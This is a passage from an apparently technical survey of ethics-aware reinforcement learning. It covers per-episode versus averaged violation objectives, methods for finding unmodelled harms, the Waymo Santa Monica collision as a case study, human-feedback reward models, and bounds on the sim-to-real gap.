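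Rosen and colleagues tested one agent that acted at random and four that learned. One learned from the task reward alone, using a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Another used PPO with a fixed penalty for moral cost. The other two agents used standard safe-learning methods. One used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and the other used constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each policy update to keep cost under the limit.

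The agent with the fixed penalty scored highest in all 14 combinations of scenario and morality chain that Rosen and colleagues report, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996. Constrained policy optimisation scored between 0.470 and 0.906. The agent with the Lagrange multiplier did worse than random in 13 of the 14.

The test didn't suit constraints, so it is weaker evidence against the general advice to use them for requirements. Rosen and colleagues set the cost limit at zero, but every option in a dilemma like the one above kills somebody, so no policy can meet that limit. A designer who wants the least bad outcome needs an ordering, and the penalty already contained one because the moral cost used the ranked weights. The agents also came from two software libraries with different settings, which may account for part of the gap. An impossible limit doesn't explain why an agent would do worse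 than random, and Rosen and colleagues don't investigate the reason. Their results are still good evidence that a developer can't expect a standard constrained learner to follow a ranking without modification.

A high score in MoralityGym can also come from incompetence. In one scenario that ranked personal harm to humans first, the random agent scored 0.955 and the agent trained on task reward scored 0.192. An agent that moves at random probably seldom pushes anyone.

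The score for each norm is an average over episodes, so an agent that pushes someone in one episode in a hundred still gets 0.99 for avoiding personal harm. During training, the penalty for breaking a rule such as "do not push" applies only the first time in each episode, although a second death still adds to the count of people harmed.

### The average episode and the average over episodes

Suppose two delivery robots each average 0.1 violations per episode. Robot A commits one violation in every tenth episode, while Robot B commits ten in every hundredth episode and none in the rest. A limit on the expected number of violations per episode can't distinguish them.

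Whether a training objective can distinguish them depends on when it applies its *utility*, the function u that turns an episode's totals into a single measure of how good the outcome was. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set out the two standard options. If G stands for an episode's totals, such as its points and violations, they are

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G]\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[u(G)\big]$$

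The first formula, called scalarised expected returns (SER), averages the returns across episodes and then applies the utility to that average. The second, called expected scalarised returns (ESR), applies the utility to each episode's return and then averages the results.

If harm grows with the square of the number of violations v in an episode, then u = −v². Under SER, both robots score −(0.1)², or −0.01. Under ESR, Robot A scores −1 in a tenth of its episodes, an average of −0.1, while Robot B scores −100 in a hundredth of its episodes, an average of −1, which is ten times worse. If harm grew in proportion to the number of violations, both robots would score −0.1 under either formula.

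The formulas can give very different results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has an example of a policy that has a higher average than another on both objectives but zero utility in every episode. This can happen when utility is the product of the two objectives. A policy that earns either 3 and 0 or 0 and 3, with equal chances, averages 1.5 on each objective, but the product is zero every time.

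Summary statistics differ in the same way:

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean violations per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Episodes with any violation | 10% | 1% |
| Episodes with more than one violation | 0% | 1% |
| Mean of the worst 10% of episodes | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 10 |

Robot B is the better choice if even one violation is intolerable, because it has fewer bad episodes, but the worse choice if one violation is tolerable and ten are a disaster. The mean of the worst 10% of episodes, or "worst-decile mean", is a common way to look for rare bad episodes, but it is the same for both robots because it averages Robot B's one terrible episode in a hundred with nine harmless ones. The cut-off for a worst-case measure needs to be about as rare as the failure it is meant to catch.

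ESR is harder to train for. Most learning algorithms estimate an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the expected future reward. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), this doesn't work when the utility isn't a simple weighted sum, so many standard methods can't optimise ESR.

### The same game under four requirements

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, found a way round this problem and compared the result with three more familiar methods. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes better tools and tries to stay alive in a world that changes from one game to the next. On top of the game they defined three dilemmas:

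- In No Killing, cows, bats and snails are easy food, and killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, the agent may harvest eight units of wood per episode, and every further unit is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, it is a violation to kill a hostile creature that was more than five squares away.

All the methods started from the same penalty of 10 points per violation. The simplest method subtracted this penalty from the game reward, and some versions also ended the episode after the first or fourth violation. The weighted method multiplied the penalty by a weight between 0.1 and 10. The constrained method used a Lagrange multiplier to keep average violations per episode at or below a limit between 0.5 and 4.

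The fourth method gave the agent a budget of k violations in each episode. For an episode with game return R and v violations, the utility is

$$u(R, v) = \frac{R}{1 + e^{-12(k + 0.5 - v)}} - v$$

The fraction works like a gate. With a budget of one and a return of 34, the utility is 34.0 with no violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. A second kill wipes out the value of everything the agent has achieved in that episode, and no other episode can make up for it. (A stricter version, with a budget of zero, charges 10 points per violation.)

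To train on this utility, Singh and colleagues rewarded the agent with the change in utility at each step. These changes add up to the utility of the whole episode, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise it. The sum is exact only without a discount, and with their discount they measured errors of up to 3 or 4 points of return. They also gave the agent its running totals of reward and violations, because the best action depends on how much of the budget is left.

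The comparison took 183 training runs, with three random seeds for each setting and a billion steps per run. Singh and colleagues then tested every agent in the same environment with all penalties switched off, for about 2,400 episodes per setting. They counted violations by comparing which creatures were alive before and after each step. Craftax's own record of kills includes only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that killed ten cows would have the same record as an agent that killed one.

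### What the averages missed

The four methods had indistinguishable average scores. The agent earned a return of about 37 without any ethical requirement. With every method, reducing violations in No Killing almost to zero lowered the return by between 5.2 and 6.2 points, or roughly 16%.

Singh and colleagues expected the tie. Mean return and mean violations depend only on how often an agent takes each action in each situation, not on whether its violations fall in the same episode. The weighted method maximises a weighted sum of those two averages, so no agent can beat a well-trained weighted agent on that sum. If the per-episode agent had come out ahead, the most likely explanation would have been that the other agents were badly tuned.

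The differences appeared when Singh and colleagues picked agents with similar returns in No Killing and looked at individual episodes:

| Requirement | Mean return | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 ± 0.07 |
| Average of at most 0.5 per episode | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 ± 0.03 |
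| Weighted penalty (weight 0.1) | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 ± 0.20 |

The agent with the per-episode budget never killed three creatures in one episode. The weighted agent killed three or more in 1.7% of its episodes. It had an incentive to keep killing because, at a weight of 0.1, it lost 1 point for each kill, while Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill was worth about 2.5 points in the game. The per-episode agent also lost 1 point for its first kill, but it would have lost nearly 35 for a second.

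The weighted agent's figures overstate the benefit of the per-episode objective. Singh and colleagues consider the match generous to the weighted agent because its return was a point higher. But higher returns in this game go with more killing, and the weighted agent committed nearly twice as many violations per step as the other two, so it would have had more bad episodes under almost any objective. The constrained agent is a fairer comparison because its return and violation rate were almost the same as the per-episode agent's. Bad episodes made up 1.3% of the constrained agent's total and 0.4% of the per-episode agent's, or about 31 against 10 out of 2,400. That difference is real and did not come with a lower return, but it is modest because the constrained agent did surprisingly well at a requirement it had not been given.

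The per-episode agent also had an advantage over the others because it received its running totals as input. To test whether this explained the result, Singh and colleagues gave the same input to agents with the ordinary weighted objective. One of these agents had a worst-decile mean of 1.12 at a return of 32.5, compared with 1.18 at a return of 32.9 for a weighted agent without the totals. The totals therefore made little difference to an agent whose objective didn't depend on how its violations were spread. Singh and colleagues didn't run the same check on the constrained agent, which would have been useful because its gap was so small.

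A larger violation budget didn't help the agent play better. When Singh and colleagues raised the budget from one violation to two and then four, the worst-decile mean number of violations rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10, while mean return fell from 34.2 to 34.0 and 33.2. They conclude that the first kill is the one the agent has an incentive to make. Imperfect training could also explain the drop in return, because an agent allowed to kill four creatures could still kill only one and score just as well.

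### Where the Craftax evidence is thin

In Sustainability, the gap looked much wider. At a mean return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had a worst-decile mean of 1.14 violations and exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes. The constrained agent's figures were 3.73 and 55%. The per-episode agent's two figures can't both describe a single set of episodes, because if 10% of the episodes had at least two violations, the worst 10% would average at least two. The figures are compatible if they are averages over training runs that turned out very differently, and Singh and colleagues report that one Sustainability run collapsed. With only three runs per setting, one collapse can change the result a lot.

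They also describe Sustainability as the weaker test for another reason. An extra unit of wood was worth about 1.1 points, but the per-episode agent lost 1 point for it, so it had little to gain from using its budget. One of the weighted agents also had better averages than the others in this dilemma.

Even without an ethical requirement, the agent made only about 14 forbidden attacks per million steps in Proportional Force, so good behaviour there is not evidence that any of the methods work. The results did show a danger in learning an ethical rule from examples. Singh and colleagues trained a second version of the utility on pairs of episodes that they had labelled as better or worse using their own rule. No episode in the Proportional Force data had more than one violation. The learned utility was wrong beyond that point, and at a game return of 40 it rated three violations above one.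 Agents trained on it lost about 1.5 points of return and were no safer.

All of this evidence comes from one game. The argument that averages hide bad episodes is mathematical and applies to any task, but how much a per-episode objective helps will depend on how strongly the task rewards an agent for breaking the rule twice.

### When an average is the right target

Singh and colleagues still see a use for averages. If an agent has a power or bandwidth budget, heavy use in one episode and light use in the next cancel out, so a limit on the average is sufficient and simpler. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average power use and delay. For a patient who undergoes a treatment once, however, a good average for other patients doesn't make up for a bad outcome.

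Some harms to people do depend on an average. A worker's risk from long-term exposure to a toxic substance depends largely on the average dose, so a low dose this month can partly offset a high one last month. The doses can offset each other because the same person receives both. Averaging over different people would treat one worker's safety as making up for another's injury.

A worker can suffer acute poisoning from one day's dose or gradual harm from a month's total. Mertens and colleagues simulated three workers of different skill sharing three tasks of different toxicity. An agent that optimized each month separately rotated the workers and kept everyone's total close to the monthly threshold, but sometimes exceeded the daily one. An agent that optimized only the long-run average kept two workers under the threshold at the expense of the least experienced. When they combined the daily,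 monthly and long-run objectives, the agent assigned that worker to the most toxic task even more often. They take this as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection, because no schedule could keep all three workers safe on every timescale. The example is deliberately simple, with three runs per method, and the combined method may have trained poorly.

A per-episode budget therefore depends on what the designer calls an episode. If the corridor robot may bump into one person per trip and makes 40 trips a day, it can bump into 40 people a day without exceeding its budget. A budget per shift would rule that out, and a budget per patient would stop the robot from bumping into the same patient every morning.

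## Finding harms that the simulator does not represent

Penalties, limits, rankings and budgets can control only the harms that a designer has decided to count. For example, a budget of one bump per patient does not protect a patient whom the robot frightens without touching. A harm that the simulator, the cost function and the test scores all leave out is an *unmodelled harm*, and someone has to look for it by other means.

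### Why more simulated trips don't help

Suppose C is the harm that the simulator counts on a trip and U is all the other harm that the same trip would cause in a real corridor. The average real harm of a policy π is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

Running more trips improves only the estimate of the first term. Going from 10,000 trips to a million would make the corridor robot's estimated bump rate ten times more precise. But if the simulator has no variable for fright, a trip that terrifies a patient gets the same score as one that doesn't, however many trips the team runs.

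More training can increase the harm. Suppose the robot can wait for a patient with a walking frame and arrive after 30 steps, or squeeze past her without contact and arrive after 28. The simulator records no harm on either trip, but waiting earns 74.0 points and squeezing past earns 75.5, so the longer the robot trains, the more reliably it will squeeze past.

After a simulation has run, a team can still measure some harms that it forgot to score. If the simulator stores everyone's position, the team can use the records of old trips to calculate how much room the robot left for people. It can't measure fright this way, because nothing in the stored data depends on whether anyone was frightened.

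### Where harms go missing

Some of the people affected never appear in the simulated state. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that residents near two of Waymo's charging stations complained of beeping and humming around the clock. The city ordered Waymo to stop using the stations overnight and then sued the company, which sued back. A driving simulator normally contains only roads and road users, so it leaves out these residents. Adding a noise penalty would have no effect until the simulator also represented the people who hear the noise.

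The cost function can also omit a harm even when the simulator represents the victim. In Austin, Tesla's robotaxis stop running at 11 p.m. Asked why they couldn't run later, Elon Musk replied that the company was working on not running over pets that are hard to see at night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). A simulator might include cats, but if the cost function counts only collisions with people and vehicles, killing a cat adds no penalty. This omission is the easiest to repair, since the designer only has to add a term to the cost function.

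Other harms happen after the episode ends. Streetsblog SF (2026) recalls a 2023 case in which a human driver hit a woman, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet. A simulated episode that stopped at the first collision would end before the dragging began. Stopping there saves computing time, but the agent never learns what to do after a crash.

A total can hide a burden that falls on one group. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that after Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, the Atlanta school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo car near a stop. If the drivers' extra work prevents collisions, the collision count stays low but does not include that work. Breaking the count down by group would show who gets hit, but someone would have to ask the bus drivers about the extra work to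 learn of it.

These omissions can overlap, and there are others, such as harms that appear only when many vehicles act alike.

### A procedure for finding them

A safety team can start by listing everyone the system might affect, including people who never use it or meet it. For the corridor robot, the list might begin with patients, nurses and visitors. It should also include the patient asleep behind a thin door, the cleaner who has to move equipment out of the robot's way, the person waiting for the parcel and the porter who used to carry it. The team should then divide any group whose members face different risks, for example by separating patients who can step aside from those who can't.

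The next step is a structured hazard study. Chemical engineers developed one of the best-known kinds, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), to find out how a plant could depart from its design. The team writes down what each part of the system should do, then combines that with a fixed set of *guide words*. The usual ones are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", along with "early", "late", "before" and "after" for timing. Each combination suggests a deviation, and the team records its possible causes, the harm that could follow and what would prevent that harm.

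Here is part of a study for the intention "the robot gives way to a person in the corridor":

| Guide word | What the robot does | Who could come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | Keeps going | The person it hits |
| More | Gives way to everybody at a busy time | A patient waiting for medicine |
| Less | Leaves a gap too narrow for a walking frame | The patient using the frame |
| As well as | Gives way and beeps | Patients asleep nearby |
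| Part of | Gives way to only the first of two people | The second person |
| Reverse | Moves towards someone while making room for another | The person behind it |
| Other than | Waits for a laundry trolley to move | A patient whose emergency team it blocks |
| Late | Stops abruptly at the last moment | A patient who is startled and falls |
| After | Drives on when the person stops moving | A patient who has collapsed |

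A bump count could detect the harm in the rows for "no", "part of" and "reverse", but not in the other six. The guide words are useful because they make the team consider deviations it would otherwise miss. They are less useful when the robot does what its designers intended. If the porter it replaced used to chat with lonely patients, losing that company harms them even when the robot delivers every parcel correctly. A study of deviations would probably miss this harm, but the patients could tell the team about it.

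The team therefore also needs to ask people what the robot ought to do, and to write the answers precisely enough for a program to follow. One format is the SLEEC rule, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns it covers. Each rule has a default response, followed by exceptions in order of priority. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. One of the rules for training sessions goes roughly like this:

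- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient,
- unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask the patient for input on a screen,
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one. If a patient has done six repetitions out of ten, has already heard the encouragement and now has a sore knee, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

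Writing a rule out this way makes it easier to criticise. De Sanctis and colleagues want the robot to try encouragement before checking for physical problems, so that it doesn't interrupt sessions needlessly. If a patient stopped because her knee hurt, the robot would therefore first encourage her to continue. The robot's main program handles severe problems, but a physiotherapist who read the rule might still want the robot to check for pain first.

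A rule also shows what the simulator lacks. This one needs variables for the number of repetitions, whether the robot has already encouraged the patient and whether the patient has a physical problem. If the simulated patient can't feel pain, no amount of training will teach the robot the last exception. (A separate program can also enforce such rules while the robot is in use.)

The answers depend on whom the team asks. De Sanctis and colleagues drafted the rules themselves from ethical principles and the robot's abilities, then revised them with outside experts. Experts may know the law and medical risks better than patients do, but patients are more likely to know which kinds of encouragement feel like nagging. A team that consulted only its own members would run into the problem of "anecdotal ethics" again.

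In the last step, the team marks each harm on its list as modelled, measured only or neither:

- A *modelled* harm affects the reward, the cost or the permitted actions, so the agent can learn to avoid it. Bumps are modelled in the corridor.
- A *measured-only* harm appears in the test results but has no effect on training. The gap that the robot leaves for a walking frame would be one, if the team calculated it from stored positions.
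- Harms marked *neither* include the beeping that wakes patients and the fall of a startled patient whom the robot never touched.

A team can sensibly measure a harm but leave it out of the agent's training. The agent cannot have learned to game a measure that was not used in training, so that measure gives a more independent check. But if the results are bad, the team will probably have to add the harm to the training and find a new check.

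Before release, the team must decide how to handle each harm marked "neither". It can add the harm to the simulator, study it in a real corridor or keep the robot out of situations where it could occur. Tesla took the last option when it limited its operating hours in Austin. The hospital could likewise ban deliveries at night, which would keep the beeping from disturbing sleep without the team having to simulate that effect.

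### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The collision shows how much the judgment of a single event can depend on which harm or duty someone chooses to measure.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, released the latest official findings on 3 March in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her with its front right corner. She fell,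 then walked to the kerb, and later reported minor injuries.

The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not include the impact speed.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If the company's figures are right, the car's fast reaction probably spared the girl a much worse injury.

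The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 28 January into a different question, whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency will also examine how the car should behave around schools, including whether it obeys speed limits, and what it did after the impact.

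Waymo's comparison starts when the girl appears. NHTSA's question also covers the seconds before, when the car could have slowed down because a child *might* appear. Some simple physics shows how much this matters. If a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its speed falls from v₀ to v₁ according to

$$v_0^2 - v_1^2 = 2ad$$

For the Waymo car, 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started braking at the same point and just as hard could therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at less than √253, or about 15.9 mph. For the modelled human, who reacts later, the difference is 17² − 14² = 93, assuming that this driver also started at 17 mph. The same sums give a rough idea of what would have happened at other speeds:

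| Speed before braking | Car's impact speed | Modelled human's impact speed | Does the car beat the human? | Does the car stop in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 23 mph | Yes | No |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | Yes | No |
| 15 mph | No impact | 11 mph | Yes | Yes |

The car does better than the modelled human at all three speeds, even when it hits the girl at 19 mph. A measure that compares impact speeds can therefore reward quick braking without penalising a careless approach. Suppose the ethical requirement is instead a duty of caution, under which a car near a school at drop-off time must travel slowly enough to stop for a child who steps out from behind a stopped car. By that standard, the car fails at 25 and 17 mph and passes at 15. It would fail at 17 mph even if no child stepped out and there were no impact speed to compare.

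These figures are approximate. They assume the girl would have appeared at the same distance from the car whatever its speed, and they omit the distance the car travels before its brakes take effect. Including that distance would make the impacts at 25 mph harder and increase the slower car's advantage. The calculation also relies on Waymo's own figure for the impact speed. Even so, it suggests that driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision, and that a car obeying the limit that applied 40 feet earlier would have had a good chance of stopping.

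The duty of caution can also be disputed. The car was going 8 mph below the posted limit, and Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, according to preliminary police information, the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. If drivers always had to be able to stop for anyone who might step out from behind a parked car, traffic in most cities would move at walking pace. So the duty has to specify when it applies. This case is a strong candidate for applying it. NHTSA's first account had the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV, but NTSB describes a queue of cars outside a school at the start of the day, and children quite predictably get out of such cars.

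To learn this duty, an agent would need variables for the school, the time of day and the spaces hidden behind stopped cars. EthicAR, the driving agent described earlier, received no information about schools or the time. It could have learned to brake well for a child it had detected, but not to slow down because it was 8:30 on a school morning.

Waymo has since introduced a benchmark that might help. The 14 mph figure came from its older model, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). Waymo (2026) says that model focuses on when a human might react to a threat, while the new one can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The new model is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), and four of that paper's seven authors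 work at Waymo. The company's announcement doesn't apply the new model to the Santa Monica collision. The most useful result from applying it would be the speed at which the modelled driver approaches the queue of cars, which the original comparison left out.

Nothing public shows that Waymo trained this car with ethics-aware reinforcement learning, so the collision is not evidence about how well such training works. The public copy of Waymo's reply to NHTSA includes questions about how its cars recognise school zones and children, but the answers are blank. When NHTSA opened a separate inquiry on 9 November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but reported no outcome. The final NTSB report may be a long way off. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report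 on that related case to take 12 to 24 months.

### Can human feedback supply what is missing?

A designer could show people pairs of outcomes, ask which is better and train the agent on their answers, instead of trying to list every harm. This seems well suited to a duty of caution, which most people can recognise more easily than define.

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this on a much starker problem. The Ethical Decision Head is a program that takes over from a car's normal driving software when braking can't prevent a collision, and it can keep the car on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers tested it on 200 written scenarios, each converted into a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each of the three directions. The program made one choice per scenario and never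 drove a simulated car.

A rulebook supplied the "correct" answers. Under its utilitarian standard, the right action was the one that killed or injured the fewest pedestrians, which meant staying on course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. Under its Kantian standard, the right action was always to stay on course. The agent learned to do so, but Mbrice and colleagues treat this only as a check that the software worked, because an agent could ignore the scenario and still get every answer right.

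The feedback came from two people from a general college population who had never formally studied either ethical theory. They looked at pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. A second program, the *reward model*, then learned a score R for each action in each scenario, using the formula

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If raters prefer A to B three times out of four, the best-fitting scores put A about 1.1 points above B. If two raters always disagree about a pair, the best-fitting scores are equal. The learned score made up 70% of the agent's reward, and basic safety constraints made up the rest. A separate penalty for casualties was off by default.

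After two million training steps, the agent matched the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). An agent that learned without human feedback, directly from a reward written by the designers, peaked at 90.3%. The gap is large but slightly overstates the second agent's advantage, because 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. That figure also does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 40.

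Mbrice and colleagues explain the low score by arguing that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, and that the agent learned this preference faithfully. They report that the agent chose self-sacrifice over strict casualty minimisation in about half the scenarios. They also suggest that the raters preferred inaction to redirecting harm, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

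The agent may not have learned a coherent moral preference. It sometimes swerved right but never left, even though swerving left was the correct action under the rulebook in half of the 200 scenarios. Neither a preference for self-sacrifice nor a reluctance to act explains this difference. According to a graph caption in the paper, the reward model also overfit to "noise" in the raters' preferences, which is hard to reconcile with faithful learning.

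The rulebook is also a problem because its utilitarian standard counts only pedestrians. If self-sacrifice means harming the people in the car to spare those outside it, it should usually agree with that standard. Mbrice and colleagues don't report how often the raters chose each kind of outcome, which would help to resolve this. They acknowledge that two raters are too few to support conclusions about people in general. The safest conclusion is that feedback from these two people, processed by this reward model, moved the agent away from the rulebook.

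The 42.5% accuracy doesn't show whether that made the agent less ethical, because it measures agreement with a rule that ignores passengers. The raters may have cared about something the rule left out, or they may have been inconsistent or swayed by what looked heroic, and the score can't distinguish these possibilities.

The casualty counts were already among the agent's 40 inputs, so the study didn't test whether feedback can correct for a harm that is missing from the state. The design of a reward model suggests that it can't. The model calculates its score from the state and the action, so it can give new weight only to a harm that the state already represents. For example, raters who objected to running over cats could teach an agent to avoid them only if its inputs included cats. If two situations look identical in the state, the same action must get the same score in both, whatever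 the raters saw.

Suppose raters compare pairs of videos of cars passing a queue of stopped traffic. They prefer the slower car 90% of the time on school mornings and 20% of the time otherwise. If one pair in 20 shows a school morning, they prefer the slower car 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 20% = 23.5% of the time overall. A reward model with no variable for schools or the time of day will learn that faster is better, so the agent will learn to pass quickly outside the school too, even though the raters judged the school mornings correctly.

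Adding more raters would reduce the influence of any one person's quirks, but it wouldn't solve this problem. Asking raters to explain their choices would help more. If a rater answers "because children were getting out of the cars," the team learns of a variable it can add to the simulator before collecting more feedback.

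## Measuring and narrowing the difference between simulator and world

A simulator can represent every harm on the team's list and still get the amount of harm wrong. For example, a simulated hospital may include patients with walking frames but let the robot stop within 20 centimetres on a floor where the real robot needs 50.

As a formula, the sim-to-real gap of a policy π is

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

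where ψ is any measure of performance, taken once in the simulator (s) and once in the real environment (r). The definition comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*. Since ψ can be any measure, one policy has many gaps. Suppose the corridor robot delivers 98% of its parcels in simulation and 96% in the hospital, but bumps into someone on 10% of simulated trips and 25% of real ones. A team that compared only deliveries would conclude that the policy had transferred well.

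### Four places to look for the gap

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the Markov decision process: observation, action, transition and reward. They apply the scheme to agents built on language models, but it comes from robotics. In the corridor, a team could test each part separately:

| Part | What might differ in the corridor | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The simulated robot knows where everyone is, while the real camera misses a patient behind a trolley | Mark where people stand in a real corridor and compare the robot's estimates |
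| Action | The real brakes respond a fifth of a second late | Command sudden stops at several speeds and loads, and time the response |
| Transition | The wheels brake as commanded but slide on a wet floor | Repeat a recorded real sequence of wheel movements in the simulator and compare the two paths |
| Reward | The simulator counts every touch, while the real bumper sensor registers only hard ones | Have people count the touches on video and compare the count with the robot's log |

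The order of the tests matters because one fault can look like another. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers an extra 30 centimetres if its brakes respond a fifth of a second late. Someone who saw only the final position might blame a slippery floor. The transition test avoids this mistake by starting from the recorded wheel movements instead of the commands. (People who react differently from simulated people also create a transition gap, but testing for that requires other methods.)

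### How much worse the real cost could be

If a team knows how inaccurate its simulator is, a standard formula limits how far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, write the limit as

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here c_max is the highest possible cost of one step, and γ is the discount factor applied to cost. The initial-state error ε₀ measures how much the simulated and real starting situations differ. The dynamics error ε_T is the average difference per step in what happens next. Both errors range from 0 to 1 and measure the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event. For example, if the dynamics error in some state is 1%, the chance of a skid might be 5% in the simulator and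 6% in reality.

With a maximum step cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the worst possible total cost is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If the starting situations match exactly and the dynamics error is 1%, the limit on the difference is

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\times\frac{0.99\times 0.01}{0.01} = 99$$

The formula therefore does not rule out that a policy with zero cost in the simulator has almost the worst possible cost in the world. An error of 0.1% still allows a difference of up to 9.9. To guarantee a difference of at most 1, the team would need a simulator with an error of about 0.01%, which is hardly realistic for a corridor full of people.

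The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice for the dynamics error, once because an error can happen at any of the roughly 100 steps that matter, and again because each error can affect the cost of roughly 100 later steps.

This counts some errors more than once. After the real robot has departed from the simulated path, a second error can't make it depart again, but the formula still adds the second error to the total. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed the double counting. If δ is the dynamics error and the starting situations and costs match, their limit becomes

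$$c_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}\right)$$

With an error of 1%, the difference can now be at most 49.7 instead of 99, and with an error of 0.1%, at most 9.0 instead of 9.9. The improvement requires a stronger assumption, because δ must be at least as large as the error in every state, while Tangri and Calliess's formula uses the average error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator.

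Lobel and Parr show that no formula based on the same information can give a tighter limit, using an example that reaches the limit exactly. In a corridor version of their example, the simulated robot never touches anyone, while the real one has a 1% chance at each step of getting stuck against a patient and then causes the maximum harm at every later step. Real bumps usually end quickly, and many of a simulator's errors have no effect on harm, so the actual difference will usually be well below the limit. The formula can't be used to calculate how far below.

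Even so, small errors accumulate. With an error of 1% per step, the simulated and real probability distributions of the robot's position may overlap by as little as 74% (0.99³⁰) after 30 steps and 37% after 100 steps.

How fast errors grow also depends on whether the robot corrects them. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), if a model is wrong by at most Δ at each step, its error after n steps is at most

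$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \cdots + K^{n-1})$$

where K is the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby situations. Suppose the simulator misplaces the robot by one centimetre per step for 30 steps. If the robot steers back towards the middle of the corridor, so that K is 0.9, the total error stays below 10 centimetres. If K is 1, it can reach 30 centimetres, and if K is 1.1, more than 1.6 metres.

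### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation is the most common way to prepare a policy for an imperfect simulator. A team lists the physical quantities it is unsure of, such as floor grip, the weight of the load and the delay in the brakes, and chooses a range for each. The training program then draws random values from those ranges for each of many simulated corridors, and trains one policy across all of them. With a limit on harm, the problem becomes

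$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right] \le d$$

where ξ is one set of random values, and J and C are the policy's expected return and cost in that version of the corridor.

The method assumes that the ranges include the real values and that the simulator has the right variables. Varying the grip of a dry floor, for instance, doesn't teach a robot about trailing cables.

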